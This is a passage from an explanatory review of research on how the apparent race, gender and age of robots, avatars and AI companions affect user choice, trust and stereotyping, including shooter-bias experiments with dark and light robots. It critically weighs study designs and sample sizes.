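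Bulk buying could make the sorting more extreme. If a hospital chain held a vote and ordered only the winning colour, all its robots would be light, even though light beat teal by only 27.9% to 23.6%. The same vote for the construction site would make all the robots teal, with no sorting by skin tone.

### What an app seller reports

Little public information exists about which looks customers of companion apps choose. In a 2025 press release, *Half of AI Girlfriend Users Choose Caucasian Characters*, the seller AIGirlfriends.ai said that 50% of its users chose Caucasian characters, 20% Latina, 19% Asian, 6% Arab and 5% Black.

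The release does not give the number of users, the period covered, who the users were or where they lived. The 50% could reflect a strong tendency for users to choose characters like themselves if nearly all the customers were White, or something quite different if half of them were Asian. The release also omits which character the app showed first and whether someone who made five characters was counted once or five times. Prices may also have influenced users' choices, as they can in Paradot.

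The company describes demand for Latina and Asian characters as "strong and growing", but it gives only one set of percentages and no earlier figures for comparison. Its head of research, who attributes the figures to a mixture of familiarity and curiosity, is also the press contact. At most, this shows that one seller reports few requests for Black characters.

Some users may not think they are choosing a race. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, interviewed 12 Americans who used AI companions. Most had never assigned a race to a companion. Replika's animated figures all have a skin tone, but one user said he assumed his was "just a random avatar". When the researchers gave participants a menu that asked for a race, most chose their own. One Asian participant said it was easier to make friends with someone similar. The menu may have created part of this preference,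 since people who had never considered the matter had to give an answer.

The participants then talked to two versions of the companion without knowing which was which. One version brought up its race, and the other had instructions not to claim a race. Nearly everyone preferred the second, and some thought it was better at playing the race they had picked. Choosing a race from a menu is therefore weak evidence that someone wants the character to talk about it.

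### Do people choose machines like themselves?

The best evidence that people choose avatars similar to themselves comes from schools and universities, where researchers have let students choose animated tutors and counsellors. The youngest students do this most. In *Investigating the Impact of Pedagogical Agent Gender Matching and Learner Choice*, Ozogul, Johnson and colleagues let 170 middle-school pupils pick one of four tutors for a lesson on electrical circuits. Of these pupils, 89% chose a tutor of their own gender, and 85% chose a tutor of about their own age over an adult. In *Animated Engineering Tutors* (Ozogul, Johnson and Reisslein, 2020), one pupil explained that a young tutor "would be like a friend teaching me".

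Older participants were less consistent in preferring characters of their own race or gender. *The impact of learner attributes and learner choice in an agent-based environment* (Kim and Wei) studied 210 White and Hispanic high-school students, who tended to choose tutors of their own gender and ethnicity. *Students' Choice of Animated Pedagogical Agents in Science Learning* (Moreno and Flowerday, 2006) found that college students of colour chose tutors of their own ethnicity significantly more often than White students did, but found no significant tendency to match gender. *Users' preference for and perception of animated pedagogical agents* (Cheney, 2014) asked 120 online workers to rate four Black and White characters and found that they did not prefer the ones who shared both their race and their gender.

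*Exploring the Effects of User-Agent and User-Designer Similarity in Virtual Human Design* (Feijóo-García, Wrenn and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of who matches an avatar to themselves, and on which traits. In the study, 481 computer science students designed an on-screen counsellor. Of these students, 72.8% gave the counsellor their own gender, 61.1% their own ethnicity and 76.9% their own country of origin. Only about a third made it roughly their own age, and most of the others made it older. The task was to help "students similar to them", which invites matching, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be for a tool that anyone might use.

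When the students then had to pick from a fixed set of pictures, they matched their own ethnicity less consistently. Among Black students, 68% picked a man who looked Black to them, but only 32% picked a Black woman. Among Latin American students, 33% picked a Latin American man and 77% a Latin American woman. The two groups are unlikely to have opposite feelings about men and women of their own ethnicity. The picture that most students took for a Latin American woman was the most popular female picture, chosen 159 times, although only 100 of the students were Latin American. Students most often explained their choices by saying the person looked approachable. One friendly face can evidently outweigh ethnicity, so a provider that wants to know which groups its customers prefer needs several faces for each group.

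### Matching gender to the job

In the counsellor study, people's tendency to choose someone like themselves also conflicted with ideas about who does which job. Of the women, 90% designed a female counsellor, but only 62% of the men designed a male one. Judging by the published figures, nearly a third of the men designed a woman. As a result, 53% of the counsellors were female, although male designers outnumbered female designers by 281 to 182.

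When asked, people associate a robot's gender with its job. In a 2012 experiment, Eyssel and Hegel gave a robot head called Flobi male or female hair and lips. Participants rated the male version more suitable for jobs such as repairs, and the female version more suitable for jobs such as childcare. But users who choose for themselves may care more about having someone like them. Engineering is a stereotypically male subject, yet in *Animated Engineering Tutors*, 40 pupils preferred a female tutor and 37 a male one. This was because about three quarters of the girls, and of the boys, chose a tutor of their own gender.

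A buyer who chooses for other people doesn't have that personal reason. The hotel manager won't be a guest at the front desk, so he or she has less reason to depart from a stereotype about receptionists. Nobody seems to have tested whether people follow job stereotypes more closely when choosing for others than when choosing for themselves, but the comparison would be easy to run.

### Does choosing change the relationship?

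Letting users choose the look of an avatar or robot could affect them through the look itself or through the act of choosing. An experiment that lets some people choose and gives everyone else a random look cannot separate these effects, because the choosers also end up with different looks. A cleaner design would give each person in the second group the look that someone in the first group had picked.

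Two experiments separate the effect of an agent's look from the effect of the user's involvement in setting it up. Liao, He and He (2020), in *Racial mirroring effects on human-agent interaction in psychotherapeutic conversations*, randomly assigned therapy chatbots to 212 people, so nobody chose. Whether the chatbot's apparent race matched the user's affected how close people felt to it, how satisfied they were and how comfortable they were confiding in it. In Sun and Sundar (2016), *Psychological importance of human agency*, 80 people used the same small humanoid robot, but some set it up themselves and others received it ready to use. Those who set it up tended to rate both the robot and the interaction more highly, partly because they felt that the robot was theirs and that they had accomplished something, although the effort of setting it up tended to lower their ratings. Assembling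 a robot also takes more work than choosing a face from a menu.

The tutor experiments tested choice more directly, and the benefits were small or absent. In the study with 334 middle-school pupils, Ozogul and colleagues let about half choose a tutor and gave the others one at random. The choosers did slightly better on the three hardest test questions (equivalent to a d of about 0.23), but they did no better on the test as a whole and did not rate the lesson more highly. In *Choosing Your Digital Teacher* (2025), 87 university students chose a tutor, were assigned one or had none, and the choosers did not learn more or feel more motivated. But with about 29 people in each group, that experiment could easily have missed a medium effect.

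Moreno and Flowerday let some students choose from ten tutors, a man and a woman from each of five ethnicities, and assigned tutors to the rest. Among the students who chose, those who picked a tutor of their own ethnicity remembered less, were worse at applying what they had learned and rated the program lower than those who picked a tutor of another ethnicity. Moreno and Flowerday attribute this to interference, meaning that the students paid attention to the tutor instead of the lesson.

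It is also possible that the students who picked a tutor of their own ethnicity would have done worse with any tutor. Because they chose their tutors, they may have differed from the other students in ways that affected their scores. In the middle-school study, for example, pupils who chose an older tutor did better on the hardest questions, but they were also older themselves and had known more about circuits before the lesson. For the same reason, an app company can't conclude that a look builds loyalty just because the customers who chose it stay longer.

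*The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) is the most relevant experiment on companions. In it, 162 American adults chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that had no avatar, an avatar they picked from a gallery or an avatar they created by describing it. Creating an avatar increased rapport, the feeling of getting on well with the chatbot, and the avatar condition accounted for about 4% of the variation in rapport. The study also measured trust, but the avatar benefit it reports is for rapport. People who created an avatar could have any look they could describe, so they may have responded to a better picture as well as to having made it.

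There is some evidence that customising a robot increases trust, but it concerns the robot's behaviour rather than its looks. In *Do it my way!* (Kapoor, Chu and Chen, 2023), 17 people tried an assistive robot with different amounts of customisation, and they trusted it more when they could customise more. This trust may have been justified, since a robot that does a task the way its user wants is more useful to that user. Changing a companion's skin or hair gives users no such reason to rely on its advice. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a study of people who customise chatbots, speculates that users may nevertheless take customisation as a sign of reliability. Some of its participants felt more attached after customising, while others used the settings to keep the AI in the role of a tool.

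The University of Chicago's *More control less connection* describes an experiment in which users saw a robot as less of a social being when they had more control over its behaviour. Changing a companion's age with a slider may have a similar effect, though the experiment did not involve appearance.

No experiment described here shows that choosing a machine's apparent race, gender or age makes people trust it more. If choosing creates a sense of ownership, that would benefit only the people who choose, not the shoppers in Yongda's showrooms.

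## Does apparent gender or age change trust and stereotyping?

A machine's look may affect how much users trust it, even when they did not choose that look. Researchers have studied this much more for apparent gender than for apparent age. Perugia and Lisy reviewed 35 papers on gender, published between 2005 and 2021, with 3,902 participants in total. Together, the papers measured 132 outcomes, from how likeable a robot seemed to how much children smiled at it.

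On 22 of those outcomes (17%), people responded differently overall to the male and female versions of the same robot. If a robot's gender never mattered, chance would produce about seven such differences, so the 22 are probably not all flukes. None of the 15 measures of liking, 10 of competence or 8 of acceptance (willingness to use the robot) showed an overall difference. The clearest pattern was stereotyping. Participants tended to rate female robots as more communal (caring and kind) and male robots as more agentic (assertive and independent), and to think each better suited to the jobs traditionally associated with that gender.

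### Stereotyping a robot without liking it less

People can stereotype two robots and still like them equally. A hotel guest might expect a female robot to be better at calming an upset child and a male one to be better at fixing the air conditioning. A researcher would find a large difference between the robots if they asked the guest about those jobs, but none if they asked how likeable the robots were.

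Perugia and Lisy point out that most of the stereotyping appeared in studies that used pictures, and that it was harder to find when people dealt with a robot in person. In a 2015 experiment by Rea and colleagues, 39 people chatted with a small humanoid robot called NAO, which the researchers referred to as "he" or "she". The pronoun did not lead people to stereotype the robot. In 2017, Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel had 120 people solve problems with NAO in stereotypically male or female school subjects. They did not stereotype the robot either, and they were more willing to learn with it again when its gender did not match the subject.

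A robot's gender can also affect how people react to one kind of behaviour without changing the average. Jackson and colleagues (2020) showed 118 people videos of NAO refusing a morally dubious request. When the robot refused bluntly, men liked the male one but not the female one, although gender made no overall difference to liking. Perugia and Lisy compare this with the way people dislike women who do not comply. But the experiment also varied who made the request, how bad it was and how bluntly the robot refused, and with so many combinations a few would differ by chance.

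The results on trust conflict. Bernotat and colleagues ran two studies, with 83 and 107 people, in which they changed only the waist, hips and shoulders of a drawn robot. People trusted the female-shaped robot more. In a study of 198 people, Law and colleagues (2020) found more trust in male robots than in female ones, but they found no difference in a second study of 421.

Whether a robot's gender matches the user's does little to predict how the user will respond. Sixteen outcomes in the review depended on that combination. People responded better to a robot of their own gender on eight of them and to one of the other gender on the remaining eight. In *Exploring the Impacts of Human-Robot Gender Match on Users' Perceptions of Robots*, Liu, Sun and colleagues analysed over 1,100 survey responses about 23 robots. They too describe earlier findings on people's preferences as inconsistent.

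Perugia and Lisy conclude that gender is more harmful than useful as a design feature, since it invites stereotyping without making robots more likeable or acceptable. Their count supports the claim that gender has little use. Gendered robots could also harm real women and men if stereotyping carries over from robots to people, but the review lists that question as a gap in the research.

### Weak cues and small samples

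Some studies may have found no effect because the effect was too small to detect, or because the robots did not seem different enough to participants. In one experiment, participants rated the "female" robot 6.07 and the "male" robot 5.50 on a seven-point gender scale. The researchers counted the design as a success because the difference was statistically significant, but both ratings were at the same end of the scale. In another experiment, 70% of participants gave a male name to a robot with a muffled female voice.

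*Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* (Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a decade of work on robots, virtual characters and other agents, and found that a third of the studies varied an agent's gender without measuring how participants perceived it. The studies that did measure it used such different methods that their results are hard to combine in a meta-analysis. This affects how to interpret the count of 22 outcomes in 132, which shows how often researchers found a difference but not how large the differences were.

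### The robot's hair or the robot's job?

In the 2012 experiment described earlier, Eyssel and Hegel showed pictures of the robot head Flobi to 30 men and 30 women, whose average age was 24. One version had long hair and more defined lips, and the other had short hair and less defined lips. Besides sorting the two versions into male and female jobs, participants rated the short-haired one as more agentic and the long-haired one as more communal.

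Hair and lips were therefore enough to bring out the whole stereotype. But according to Perugia and Lisy, each participant judged both versions. Someone who sees the same head with two hairstyles and is asked which would be better at repairs can easily guess what the study is about. Some participants may have reported a stereotype they knew of but did not share.

Neuteboom and de Graaf (2021), in *People's Perceptions of Gendered Robots Performing Gender Stereotypical Tasks*, showed each of their 89 participants only one version of a robot. It was a picture of Pepper, a white humanoid robot, with either a blue tie and the name Alexander or a pink scarf and the name Alexandra. They also varied the robot's hospital job, which was either analytical (studying medical data and suggesting treatments) or social (listening to patients with chronic diseases and offering emotional support).

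Participants then rated the robot on seven-point scales for capacity trust (confidence that it can do the job), moral trust (confidence that it is sincere and ethical), competence and warmth. The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's d.

| Rating | Effect of the task | Effect of the robot's gender |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | 0.47 (significant) | 0.25 |
| Competence | 0.58 (significant) | 0.17 |
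| Moral trust | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Warmth | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The robot's task affected capacity trust about twice as much as its gender did, and perceived competence more than three times as much. People who read about the analytical task rated the robot's competence 0.6 points higher than people who read about the social one, whether the robot was named Alexander or Alexandra. The robot's gender made a difference of about 0.2 points. Whether the task suited the robot's gender had almost no effect on trust.

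Neuteboom and de Graaf suggest that people see robots mainly as tools and expect them to be better with data than with feelings. If so, the strongest stereotype in the experiment was about robots, and gender stereotypes were much weaker. A 2014 experiment by Kuchenbrandt and colleagues fits this explanation. 73 people sorted objects into a sewing box or a toolbox while a NAO robot gave instructions. Those who had the sewing box were less willing to accept the robot's help on a future task, but they also made more mistakes, so sorting the sewing items may have been harder.

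The Pepper experiment was too small to rule out an effect of gender. With about 45 people per robot, it could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.6 or larger, and all the gender effects in the table were far smaller. Gender had larger estimated effects than the task on moral trust and warmth, although none of these four effects was significant. The tie was also a weak gender cue. When 12 other people rated the pictures from 1 (mostly male) to 9 (mostly female), they gave Alexandra 7.67 and Alexander 5.56, so even Alexander was slightly on the female side.

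In an update to their review, Perugia and Lisy mistakenly report that neither gender nor task affected people's perceptions in this experiment. The error leaves out the most useful result. A hospital that buys such a robot can expect the robot's job to affect trust in its abilities more than whether it wears a scarf or a tie.

### Gender in words and gender in faces

Larger experiments suggest that it matters how people learn a machine's gender. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports two, with 2,505 participants in all. Participants worked together in an online game to identify a robber in a visual puzzle. They believed an AI manager would then choose the best player for a bonus, but the choice was random. Afterwards they rated the manager's trustworthiness, fairness, competence and leadership, among other things.

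In the text experiment, 1,157 people read a short description that called the manager "she", "he" or just "the manager". The description also presented the manager either as a confident problem-solver or as someone who struggled with complex problems and gave in to opposition. The manager's gender had no significant effect on any rating.

Winning or losing had by far the strongest influence. Winners trusted the manager about half a standard deviation more than losers did. The description of the manager's ability mattered less (d of about 0.24 for leadership), and mostly to losers.

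The other experiment used faces instead of descriptions. Han and colleagues made the faces by reverse correlation, in which people repeatedly pick the image that best fits a description and researchers average the chosen images. This time, participants rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, particularly when they had won. The difference largely disappeared when they had lost.

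The researchers had not expected this bias. Stereotypes about leadership usually favour men, and two of the three had found in an earlier study that people judged female AI managers more harshly than male ones after an unfavourable decision. The new result also differs from the earlier robot studies, in which gender had no overall effect on perceived competence.

The two experiments differ in more than whether they presented gender through text or a face. A face made by reverse correlation shows whatever people imagine when they think of a female manager, which could include a friendlier expression as well as feminine features. The experiment with faces also conveyed the manager's ability through the face instead of the text. A better test would give everyone the same description of the manager's ability and show half of them a face as well.

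Gender may also matter to users of chatbots. *Why Female Virtual Conversational Agents Exhibit Greater Social Presence* reports two studies, one with avatars and one with chatbots. Both found an indirect effect in which people saw female agents as more sociable, and this was linked to a stronger sense of being with someone. There was no similar indirect effect through perceived morality. A company that wants a friendly chatbot might therefore benefit from making it female, but the benefit would come from a stereotype.

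### Do neutral designs help?

One response is to give the machine a neutral face. In *The design of neutrality*, an experiment from the University of Siena, Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) tested such faces on 120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people (people who do not identify as simply male or female). None of the 35 papers in the robot review reported any non-binary participants.

Participants thought they were giving feedback on a prototype virtual assistant. Each saw nine computer-generated faces (three masculine, three feminine and three neutral) with no hair, body or voice. They rated each face on agency, communion, likeability and attractiveness. They also rated their willingness to interact with the avatar, a measure that included how far they would trust it.

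The avatar's gender had no significant effect on any of these ratings. Because there was no measurable stereotyping, the experiment could not show whether neutral faces reduce it. The researchers think the facial cues were too subtle without hair, make-up or clothes. The experiment may also have missed a moderate effect, because with only three faces of each kind, it is hard to separate the effect of gender from ordinary differences between individual faces.

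The participants' own gender mattered much more. Non-binary people gave lower ratings than men and women on every question, and they did not prefer the neutral faces. Their average willingness to interact was 2.77 out of 7, compared with 4.20 for women and 4.52 for men.

Reina and colleagues offer several explanations. Non-binary participants may have recognised questions about leadership and tenderness as gender stereotypes and rejected them. They may also have disliked seeing gender as a line from masculine to feminine with neutral in the middle, or found the faces too bare to express any identity. The non-binary group also scored much lower on questionnaires about sexism and attitudes to men. When the researchers controlled for those scores, the gap was no longer significant for agency, communion and likeability, but it remained for attractiveness and willingness to interact.

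The researchers conclude that neutral avatars may even be detrimental, and they recommend avatars that mix masculine and feminine features and let users customise them. The data are not enough to support this, because non-binary participants were as unenthusiastic about the masculine and feminine faces as about the neutral ones, and nobody saw a face with mixed features. The experiment gives providers a reason to doubt that non-binary users will like a neutral face, but it doesn't show what they would like instead.

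Reina and colleagues review more encouraging research on voices. Project Q is a synthetic voice pitched where typical male and female voices overlap. About half of the 4,600 people who evaluated it could not tell its gender, while the rest heard a man or a woman. In other experiments, an ambiguous voice made people less likely to assign a gender to a robot, even when the robot had stereotypically gendered attributes. Danielescu and colleagues (2023) worked with non-binary and transgender people to design a voice called Sam, which non-binary users were more likely than others to prefer. Sam blends masculine and feminine vocal features, so it is closer to the mixed avatars that the Siena researchers recommend than to the bare faces they tested.

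### People assign a gender anyway

Pepper's makers designed the robot to be gender-ambiguous, but Seaborn and colleagues report that people may see it as a boy in Japan and as a woman in Western countries. *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) notes that users often assign a gender to systems such as ChatGPT even without explicit cues.

People will assign a gender even to a machine with no human features, as they do with the Roomba. Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez (2023), in *Exploring Human's Gender Perception and Bias toward Non-Humanoid Robots*, asked 150 people about two four-legged robots, Spot and Mini-Cheetah, and a commercial drone. On a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine), Spot averaged 3.95, the drone 3.61 and Mini-Cheetah 3.1, almost exactly neutral. Participants also rated how well each robot would do in ten jobs. Spot scored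 3.58 for traditionally male jobs, such as firefighter and miner, and 2.18 for traditionally female ones, such as nurse and receptionist. Mini-Cheetah scored slightly higher for the female jobs (2.78) than for the male ones (2.26).

The robots' size and weight could also explain those job ratings, since Spot is bigger and heavier than Mini-Cheetah and a sturdy robot suits a mine. The survey counted words such as "heavy" and "rugged" as masculine, although they describe Spot accurately. The questions may also have produced some of the gendering. In a pilot study, several people joked or brushed the question aside when asked a robot's gender, and Perugia and Lisy warn that people may assign a gender only because a researcher asks for one.

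A follow-up survey came closer to isolating gender. Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez used an image generator to redesign Spot in feminine, masculine and dog-like versions, and gave the feminine and masculine versions voices to match. Each of 120 people saw one of these versions or the original. People rated the masculine version more suitable for the ten jobs overall (3.42 out of 5, compared with 3.01 for the feminine one), but felt more comfortable around the feminine version (4.2, compared with 2.9). They also preferred the masculine Spot as a teammate for a jungle rescue, and slightly preferred the feminine one for a cooking competition.

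These figures are rough, because each version had about 30 people and the redesigned bodies may have differed in apparent strength. They do show why a single question about trust can mislead a buyer. People may feel most at ease with one robot but prefer a different one in an emergency, so a hotel that asked guests only about comfort would not learn which robot they would follow out of a burning building.

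In a 2022 study by Nomura and Suzuki, cited by Reina and colleagues, people with stronger gender stereotypes were more likely to associate female-looking robots with caregiving and customer service. People who worked in these roles, including nurses and counsellors, relied less on gender. Ratings from the general public may therefore not predict well how hospital staff would react to a robot colleague.

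### Childlike looks

There is much less evidence on apparent age than on gender, and most of it concerns childlike features. In the study of 80 robots described earlier, childlike features made robots seem warmer but less suited to performing tasks.

An older experiment gives a more favourable picture. In 2006, Powers and Kiesler showed 98 people videos of a robot giving health advice. They made it look childlike by shortening its chin, and gave it a male or female voice. Perugia and Lisy report how many people in each group said that they would follow its advice:

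| Robot | Would follow its advice |
|---|---|
| Childlike, male voice | 100% |
| Adult, male voice | 91% |
| Childlike, female voice | 91% |
| Adult, female voice | 50% |

The childlike look did not put people off, and with a female voice it seems to have helped a lot. But the experiment also included muffled versions of both voices, so if the researchers divided people evenly among the voices and chin lengths, each percentage comes from about a dozen people. The difference between 91% and 100% is then one person. The 50% figure reflects a larger gap, but that gap is still only about five people. The participants also did not have to act on the advice.

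People may trust a babyish face because it seems honest. Barrow and Moore (2025) tested this idea, which comes from research on human faces, in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Social Robot*. The earlier research found that people tend to trust adults with large eyes, round faces and thin eyebrows, and that courts find babyfaced defendants guilty less often.

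The experiment used Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto a mask from inside. Each of 32 people sat in front of it and saw eight faces, which combined large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thick or thin eyebrows. For each face, they rated the robot's trustworthiness and played a trust game, in which a player decides how many tokens to give a partner. The tokens multiply in value, and the partner then decides how many to give back, so a player who gives more takes a bigger risk. Participants did not find out what the robot gave back, so one face's behaviour could not affect how they treated the next.

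Round eyes increased trust on both measures. Faces with round eyes averaged about 4.3 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.7 for those with narrow eyes. Larger eyes did not increase trust, though the babyface theory predicts that they would. Some participants found them "very intense" or "alien in appearance". Thin eyebrows seemed to increase trust slightly, but the difference was not quite significant.

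This only partly supports the idea that people trust young faces more. Barrow and Moore did not ask how old the faces looked, so people may have responded to the round eyes for some other reason. The researchers also point out that eye shape varies between populations, and their 32 participants all came from one British university. A provider that rounded a robot's eyes to make it seem more trustworthy might change its apparent ethnicity as well as its apparent age.

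Neither experiment tested whether a childlike robot seems less threatening than an adult-looking one. The court research makes this plausible, but a robot's size and movements may matter more than its chin length to someone standing next to it.

### Older looks and older users

These experiments compared childlike faces with adult ones. None of the robots looked elderly, so the results don't show whether grey hair and wrinkles would make a robot doctor seem wiser or a robot porter less capable.

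In the earlier studies, pupils mostly chose tutors of their own age, and university students mostly designed older counsellors. So young people may want someone their own age to learn with and someone older to confide in, but nobody measured whether the students trusted an older counsellor more.

Little is known about what older users prefer, because researchers have seldom asked them. Of the papers in the robot review, 60% used samples of people aged 18 to 30, 20% used adults over 30 and 20% used children. The average age was 29 in the Pepper experiment, 32 in the Siena one and 25 in the Furhat one. Results from such young samples are a weak basis for choosing a robot for people in their eighties.

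Researchers used a card game to encourage older adults to talk openly about trust in robot assistants for elderly care. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (Korpan, 2024) summarises the results, whose themes included privacy, control, companionship and scepticism. A young or old face might affect some of these, such as companionship, but it would not protect a resident's privacy. Korpan argues that people should help design the questionnaires that measure their trust, since standard ones mostly reflect the views of robotics experts, students and online workers.

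A care home could apply the same idea to appearance before buying a robot. It could let residents use the same robot with a younger and an older face for a few weeks, then ask which version they would rather keep.

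## Do people respond to a machine's apparent race?

The best-known experiment on a robot's race measured how quickly people decided to shoot it, whereas most experiments on a robot's gender or age asked people to rate it. In *Robots and racism*, Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018) added pictures of dark and light robots to a computer task that psychologists use to study bias against Black men.

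### The shooter-bias task

In the task, which dates from 2002, the participant plays a police officer who must shoot anyone holding a gun and spare anyone holding something harmless, such as a wallet or a soda can. Each round, as described in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White* (Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2019), begins with a fixation point shown for half a second, followed by one to four empty scenes, so the participant cannot predict when a figure will appear. The figure then appears for 850 milliseconds, and the participant presses a key to shoot or to hold fire. After two seconds of feedback, the next round begins.

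Researchers average the reaction times for correct answers. They then check whether the target's colour affects people differently when it is armed and when it is not:

bias = (time to spare unarmed dark targets − time to spare unarmed light targets) + (time to shoot armed light targets − time to shoot armed dark targets)

The result is zero if colour makes no difference. With human targets it is usually positive, because people are quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, and slower to decide against shooting unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. Addison and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 42 studies that supports this pattern. In the original experiment, Black and White Americans showed it about equally.

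Bartneck and colleagues used pictures of men from the original experiment for half of their targets. The other half showed Nao, the small humanoid robot used in several of the gender experiments, with its white plastic recoloured to match the skin of a Black or a White person. The Daily Signal, an American news site, reports a sample of 163 Americans, of whom 126 were White and seven Black. That figure may cover only one experiment, because Bartneck mentions two online experiments in an interview for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, *Humans Show Racial Bias Towards Robots of Different Colors* (Ackerman, 2018).

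Participants treated the robots much as they treated the men. They shot armed dark robots faster than armed light ones, and they were quicker to decide not to shoot unarmed robots when the robots were light. The researchers based their claim on the speed of these responses, but The Next Web's *Scientists determine 'shooter bias' extends to black robots* (2018) reported that people were "more likely to shoot" the dark robots.

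The team also asked a separate group of people only what race each robot was. "Does not apply" was the first option on the list, but only 11.3% chose it for the dark robot and 7.5% for the light one. People seem to assign a race to a robot when a researcher gives them a list of races. The evidence on whether that race affects how they behave toward the robot is more controversial, according to *Robotics has a race problem*.

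### Did questions about race cause the bias?

Priming occurs when a cue brings a stereotype to mind and so affects what people do next. He and colleagues cite a well-known example in which Asian American women did better at mathematics after a reminder that they were Asian and worse after a reminder that they were women.

In *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?* (2018), Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard argued that Bartneck's team had primed its participants. Before the shooting task, participants classified robots as White or Black and answered questions about their attitudes to Black and White Americans. Bartneck told Ackerman that race never came up during the main part of the study. That does not answer the objection, because participants may still have had the earlier questions in mind.

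Ogunyale and colleagues ran an experiment that left out such questions but used a different task. They showed 198 online workers videos of either a black or a white version of a robot about 27 cm tall, making gestures meant to look happy or angry. People recognised anger 64% of the time in the black robot and 59% in the white one. They recognised happiness about half the time in both, and the perceived intensity of the emotions did not differ significantly.

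The researchers concluded that people who haven't been primed to think about race judge robots by what the robots do. Their experiment cannot show this because it had no primed group for comparison. They also asked participants about their own ethnicity at the start, which may have primed them, and did not check whether anyone saw a small black plastic robot as a Black person.

Addison and colleagues tested the objection more directly by repeating the shooting task with 106 Americans. They removed the pictures of men, so that participants could not carry over a reaction from a Black man to a dark robot, and moved the questions about the robots' race to the end. The opening questionnaire still asked participants their own race, which may have prompted them to think about race, though less strongly than questions about the robots' race would.

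Part of the bias remained. People took 5 milliseconds longer to spare unarmed dark robots than unarmed light ones in the first half of the task, and 8 milliseconds longer in the second. They shot armed robots of both colours equally fast and made no more mistakes with one colour than the other. The bias, calculated with the formula above, was about 6 milliseconds in the first half and 7 in the second.

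Those differences are much smaller than the variation between people. Participants' average times had a standard deviation of about 54 milliseconds, so an 8-millisecond gap gives a d of about 0.15, below the usual threshold for a small effect. The researchers could detect it because they compared each person's reactions to dark and light robots over 128 decisions. A hotel guest would not notice taking 8 milliseconds longer to respond to a receptionist robot. The result matters because it suggests an association that people might not admit to or know they have.

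### The brown robot

In a second experiment, Addison and colleagues added a brown robot and two other models, InMoov and Robosapien. Each of the 312 participants saw one model in all three colours. Across the whole group, colour no longer had a significant effect on how people treated armed and unarmed robots (p = 0.073, above the usual 0.05 threshold). The table shows how long people took, in milliseconds, to spare an unarmed robot in each experiment.

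| Experiment and robot | Dark | Brown | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: Nao, first half | 638 | – | 633 |
| First: Nao, second half | 627 | – | 619 |
| Second: Nao | 612 | 613 | 615 |
| Second: InMoov | 600 | 595 | 600 |
| Second: Robosapien | 595 | 583 | 586 |

The researchers suggest that a more diverse set of robots may reduce racial bias. People can easily sort robots of two colours into opposed groups, and a third colour makes this harder. Participants' answers about race fit this explanation. In the first experiment, 47% of people called the dark Nao Black, but in the second only 28% did, and almost as many (22%) called it Latino. If fewer people saw the robot as Black, fewer would have applied a stereotype about Black people to it.

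In a 2012 study with human targets, participants still showed a bias against Black men when the task also included Latino and Asian men. If people reacted to dark robots because they saw them as Black, the bias should also have remained when the brown robot was added. Its disappearance might mean that a robot's race is a much weaker cue than a person's.

The second experiment was also less sensitive. Each participant made only 60 decisions across six combinations of colour and object, or ten per combination, compared with 32 in the first experiment. Random variation in a person's average shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions, so these averages were about 1.8 times as noisy. Only about a third of the participants saw Nao. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of 5 or 8 milliseconds. Its participants were also nine years younger on average than those in the first,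 and the team took new photographs of the robots.

The bias also did not disappear for every robot. People took significantly longer to spare the dark Robosapien than the light one (by 9 milliseconds) or the brown one (by 12 milliseconds). Both gaps are larger than any in the first experiment. Addison and colleagues report them in a footnote, but conclude that the bias disappeared whichever robot people saw. They did not test InMoov or Robosapien without a brown version, so only the results for Nao can show that a bias disappeared.

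A better test would randomly assign people to see robots in either two colours or three, with the same number of decisions for each colour. Until someone runs it, a provider has little reason to think that adding a brown robot to its range will make buyers less biased.

### Painted machines and lifelike faces

In *Are Black Robots Like Black People?*, Louine, May and colleagues (2018) asked 504 adults about everyday encounters with robots, using pictures of a robot in black, yellow and a neutral beige. According to Pacific Standard's *Racism May Extend to Robots*, 253 people rated the robots' traits, and the other 251 imagined walking past one in various places. Colour did not affect how capable the robot seemed, but people saw the black robot as stronger than the yellow one and more often said they would move away from it than from either of the others.

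The robot looked clearly mechanical, so people may have been reacting to the paint. The beige robot also tended to score higher on strength and lower on friendliness than the yellow one, which suggests that yellow looks cheerful on a machine. The wish to move away is harder to explain this way, because it set the black robot apart from both of the others. Still, a black machine might remind people of military equipment as well as of Black people.

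Race is much easier to see in androids, robots that closely imitate a human face and skin. In *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*, Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018) studied YouTube comments on videos of three female androids: Bina48 (which looks Black), Nadine (White) and Yangyang (Asian). They compared these with comments on videos of the singer Beyoncé Knowles, the actor Cameron Diaz and the model Liu Wen. Six assistants who did not know the hypothesis marked a comment as dehumanising if it was sexually objectifying, racist or abusive.

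| Apparent race | Dehumanising comments on the android | Dehumanising comments on the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 42% | 11% |
| Asian | 36% | 17% |
| White | 18% | 13% |

These gaps are far larger than anything in the shooting experiments, and nobody had prompted the commenters to think about race. But there was only one android for each race, and the three differ in other ways. Bina48, for example, is a talking head without a body, which some viewers may find disturbing whatever its colour. There were also only 90 comments for Bina48, 162 for Nadine and 76 for Yangyang. And the definition includes racial stereotypes, which people seldom direct at a White face, so there would be some gap even if all three androids attracted equal amounts of sexual and violent abuse.

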